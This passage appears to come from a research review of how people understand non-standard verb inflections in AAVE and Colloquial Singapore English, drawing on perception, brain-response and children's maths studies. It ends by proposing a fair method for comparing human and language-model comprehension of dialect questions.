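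People who mainly speak Standard English know something about the agreement rules of AAVE. After hearing recordings of AAVE speakers, they rated "They was happy" as something an AAVE speaker might say and "He were happy" as less likely. This matches AAVE grammar, which extends "was" to plural subjects but doesn't extend "were" to singular ones. Morpheus doesn't make this distinction and could produce either sentence.

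The speaker's voice also affected what listeners heard. In "He sits still", the -s of "sits" runs into the s of "still", so a listener can't tell "sits" from "sit". Participants were more likely to write "He sit still" when they heard an AAVE speaker's voice. People who spoke both dialects and people who spoke only Standard English still wrote the standard form more often overall.

The fourth experiment tested interpretation. Participants heard sentences such as "The ducks swim in the pond" and chose a matching picture while a camera tracked their eyes. The s at the start of "swim" makes "duck" and "ducks" sound alike, so only the verb shows how many ducks there are. In Standard English, the bare verb "swim" means there are several, but in AAVE it can also describe a single duck. Participants looked at and chose the single duck more often when they heard an AAVE speaker, and people who spoke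 both dialects did so more often than people who spoke only Standard English.

A listener who applies only Standard English rules would therefore picture several ducks when an AAVE speaker meant one. Inflection alone causes this misunderstanding, but only when the sounds run together. On a page, "duck" and "ducks" look different, so the reader doesn't need the verb to tell them apart. However, the reader can't hear a voice, which the listeners in the experiment used to decide which grammar to apply. Typed AAVE can be easier to understand than speech when a noun or a time word makes the meaning plain, and harder when the reader doesn't know which dialect the writer uses.

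### What brain responses add

Brain-response studies show that listeners notice unfamiliar forms, but not necessarily that they misunderstand them. Researchers place electrodes on the scalp, play many sentences and average the voltage recorded after the word of interest. One response, the P600, is a positive voltage that typically appears about 600 milliseconds after a word that doesn't fit the sentence's grammar. Many researchers interpret it as a sign of the listener repairing or reanalysing the sentence.

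*Neural patterns elicited by sentence processing uniquely characterize typical development, SLI recovery* reports a larger P600 when a verb lacked its third-person -s than when it had one. The effect did not differ significantly between participants with and without a history of language impairment. Participants therefore noticed the missing -s, even though the ending adds almost nothing to the meaning. This counts against the idea that people ignore non-standard inflections, but it is compatible with the idea that they correct for them.

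Listeners' responses to non-standard inflections depend on which dialects they speak. In *Bidialectal and monodialectal differences in morphosyntactic processing of AAE and MAE*, Garcia, Shen and colleagues (2022) compared 15 people who spoke both AAVE and Standard English with 12 who spoke only Standard English. Participants heard sentences such as "The black cat lap the milk" and "The black cat laps the milk". The P600, a brain response associated with processing grammar, differed between the groups. With so few participants, the size of the difference is uncertain.

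*Are our brains more prescriptive than our mouths?* studied double modals, which are not inflections. Some speakers in the southern United States use them to express uncertainty, as in "might could". The study compared young adults who were familiar with the construction with others who were not. Experience with the dialect affected brain responses and behaviour differently. A listener's brain response to an unfamiliar form may therefore not show in their judgement of the sentence, and the reverse is also possible.

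In *How do Listeners Form Grammatical Expectations to African American Language?*, listeners heard one Black speaker from the Midwest who used both dialects. The sentences contained forms that were grammatical in Standard English, grammatical only in AAVE, or ungrammatical in every variety. Listeners might tune their expectations to the dialect, accepting an AAVE form from this speaker but not an error, or they might loosen their expectations in general. The results supported a mixture of the two. Maher's ratings are consistent with this, since both groups thought ungrammatical sentences were more likely from AAVE speakers than from Standard English speakers, though this isn't how people actually talk.

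A listener who "corrects" inflections by treating every AAVE sentence as loosely formed Standard English will understand "He seem nice" but will misunderstand unfamiliar forms that have a meaning of their own, such as habitual "be".

### Standard English endings and AAVE-speaking children

Dialect speakers can also have trouble with standard inflections. A child who grows up saying "Mary make coffee" hears "Mary makes coffee" at school, and the ending may carry no information in the child's own grammar. Experiments with children have found that speakers of either dialect can have difficulty using a feature as a cue when their own dialect lacks it. Byrd (2024), in *Understanding How African American English-Speaking Children Use Inflectional Verb Morphology*, starts from the hypothesis that such differences make it harder for AAVE-speaking children to use contrasts such as "was" and "were"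 to understand sentences and learn words.

Terry, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *African American English speaking 2nd graders, verbal–s, and educational achievement*, recorded the brain responses of AAVE-speaking children aged about seven and a half. Of the 32 children who took part, 22 produced usable data. The children heard 144 sentences like "One kid from Swan Village eats chocolate cake", each in one of four forms. The researchers spliced the recordings so that every ending sounded the same. After each sentence, a second cartoon character spoke another, and the child had to say whether the two were identical.

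| Form | Grammatical in AAVE | Grammatical in Standard English | Correct in the matching task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kid eats | no | yes | 83.8% |
| One kid eat | yes | no | 79.2% |
| Six kids eats | no | no | 78.4% |
| Six kids eat | yes | yes | 78.8% |

"One kid eats" produced a voltage of −8.6 microvolts at the front of the head between 200 and 400 milliseconds after the verb, compared with +1.2 for "one kid eat". The negativity lasted until about 900 milliseconds. Terry and colleagues interpret the early part as trouble fitting the -s ending into the sentence and the later part as extra load on working memory.

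"Six kids eats" produced a weaker early negativity followed by a positive voltage, similar to the response to a familiar ending in the wrong place. Terry and colleagues think the children mistook the -s on the verb for a plural ending. If so, the -s misled them about number, since in Standard English it indicates one kid.

In the matching task, the children did best on "one kid eats", the form that produced the strongest brain response. Terry and colleagues suggest that the form caught the children's attention because teachers insist on it. A brain response to an ending therefore doesn't show that a child has failed to understand the sentence. The evidence for this advantage was weaker when the researchers analysed the results by sentence instead of by child.

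It is also uncertain how unfamiliar the -s is to these children. Terry and colleagues, like many linguists, assume that AAVE has no such ending, but they acknowledge that others disagree. On a short speaking test, the children used it in about 39% of the places where Standard English requires it. When the tester asked one child to repeat an answer, the child replied, "Oh, do you want me to put that -s on it?"

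### Maths problems with and without the -s

Eighteen of the same children then solved 60 spoken addition and subtraction problems, 20 in each of three wordings. The problems used only single-digit numbers, and the children could hear each one up to three times. These are the percentages they answered correctly.

| Wording | Addition | Subtraction | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cook makes chili. He uses... | 81.7 | 60.0 | 70.8 |
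| The cook make chili. He use... | 87.8 | 68.3 | 78.1 |
| The cooks make chili. They use... | 86.1 | 67.8 | 76.9 |

The children scored 6.7 points lower with the -s than their average on the two wordings without it, a difference of between one and two questions out of 20. The difference was significant across children (p < 0.05) but not quite across problems (p = 0.06).

The plural wording, "The cooks make chili", is correct in both dialects, and the children did almost as well on it as on the AAVE wording. A test writer could therefore avoid most of the disadvantage by using plural subjects.

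The sample was small, at eighteen children, and had no comparison group of children who speak only Standard English. If such children also did worse with "makes", the cause would be something about the longer verb and not the dialect. This seems unlikely, since the recordings were matched for length and pitch, but only a comparison group could rule it out.

An older analysis by some of the same researchers used a standard maths test to divide 75 AAVE-speaking pupils into three groups by how strongly the -s ending affected them. The model predicted that, without this effect, the average child in the most affected group, about 15% of the pupils, would get 9% more questions right. Most of the pupils were less affected, so an average over all AAVE speakers can hide a large disadvantage for a few.

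The children listened to the problems, so trouble with spelling or decoding print can't explain the results. The results are weak evidence about adults, because adult AAVE speakers have usually had years of schooling in Standard English, and the dialect speakers in Maher's and Garcia's studies used both varieties.

### Colloquial Singapore English

None of these experiments used CSE, and their results don't apply to it directly, because CSE speakers use different forms and many Singaporeans switch between CSE and Standard English every day. The evidence from Singapore concerns acceptance and translation rather than understanding. In Tan and Mycock's study, 80 young Singaporeans, all native speakers, judged how natural sentences sounded.

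Without the surrounding conversation, neither a machine nor a human reader, Singaporean or foreign, can tell what time Ng and Chan's example "I go down eat" refers to. When a word such as "yesterday" gives the time, a reader new to Colloquial Singapore English would probably get the tense right.

Outsiders have more difficulty when a familiar form has an unfamiliar meaning. In "John never eat durian", for example, "never" refers to a single past occasion, and a foreign reader might misunderstand the sentence without noticing.

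A test of how well people understand CSE would have to include both kinds of sentence and ask about their content ("Has John ever eaten durian?"), because asking readers whether they understood would miss the second kind. Singaporean readers' answers would show how much of the meaning is recoverable, and comparing them with answers from readers elsewhere would show how much depends on knowing the variety.

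### What a fair comparison of people and models would require

The experiments with people mostly used speech, short isolated sentences and several features at once. The tests of models used text, and their tasks ranged from finding an answer in a passage to multiple choice. Putting the court reporters' 33% beside a model's F1 would therefore be meaningless. A fair comparison would give people and models the same items and the same task:

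1. Collect typed questions from AAVE or CSE speakers and have each writer confirm what they meant.
2. Prepare a Standard English version of each question, and another that differs from it only in the inflections that the writer used.
3. Give each person a passage and one version of the question, never two versions of the same question.
4. Give models the same passages and questions.
5. Score both against the answer to the question that the writer intended.

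The inflection-only version separates the effect of endings from the effects of vocabulary, spelling and missing words. With Morpheus and rule-generated text, the reference answer belongs to the original sentence and may not fit the altered one. Having the writers confirm the meaning avoids this problem. A person who takes the habitual "be" in "Who be at the front desk?" to mean "is" may answer quickly and confidently, but wrongly.

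The choice of people matters as much as the choice of questions. Readers who know the dialect show what a competent reader can get from the text, while those who don't show how hard it is for an outsider. If only outsiders took part, a model could match human performance by making the same mistakes they make with habitual "be". For a company that wants to serve AAVE speakers, the relevant standard is another AAVE speaker. Tan and colleagues' argument that systems should handle these inflections requires only that the people who use them understand them.

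Such a study would have to be large. Suppose readers answer 90% of Standard English questions correctly and 85% of the questions with altered inflections. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 680 independent answers to each version. Detecting a drop from 90% to 88% would take about 3,800. The Morpheus ratings came to 390 per dataset for each group of raters.

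In the rule-by-rule test of 2025, optional plural marking lowered language models' scores by 0.27 points on the questions it changed. Detecting a loss of about that size in people would take well over 100,000 answers per version. Testing the same people on closely matched questions, as the maths study did with only 18 children, would reduce that number, but a loss that small would still be impractical to detect. Researchers could realistically show that people lose less than some stated margin, such as 2 points, which is a more precise claim than "unimpaired".

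In a test, people and models should also get the same context, including any earlier messages. Maher's listeners used a speaker's voice to decide which grammar to apply. A reader of a typed question cannot hear the sender, but in real life may know who sent the message or see the rest of the conversation.

Finally, people in conversation can ask what someone meant. Philadelphia's court protocols instruct reporters to ask when in doubt, but many reporters told the researchers they felt discouraged from doing so. Researchers could let both people and models reply with a question, and score a clarifying question such as "Do you mean who usually works there?" separately from a wrong answer, since either reply would score 0 under F1.
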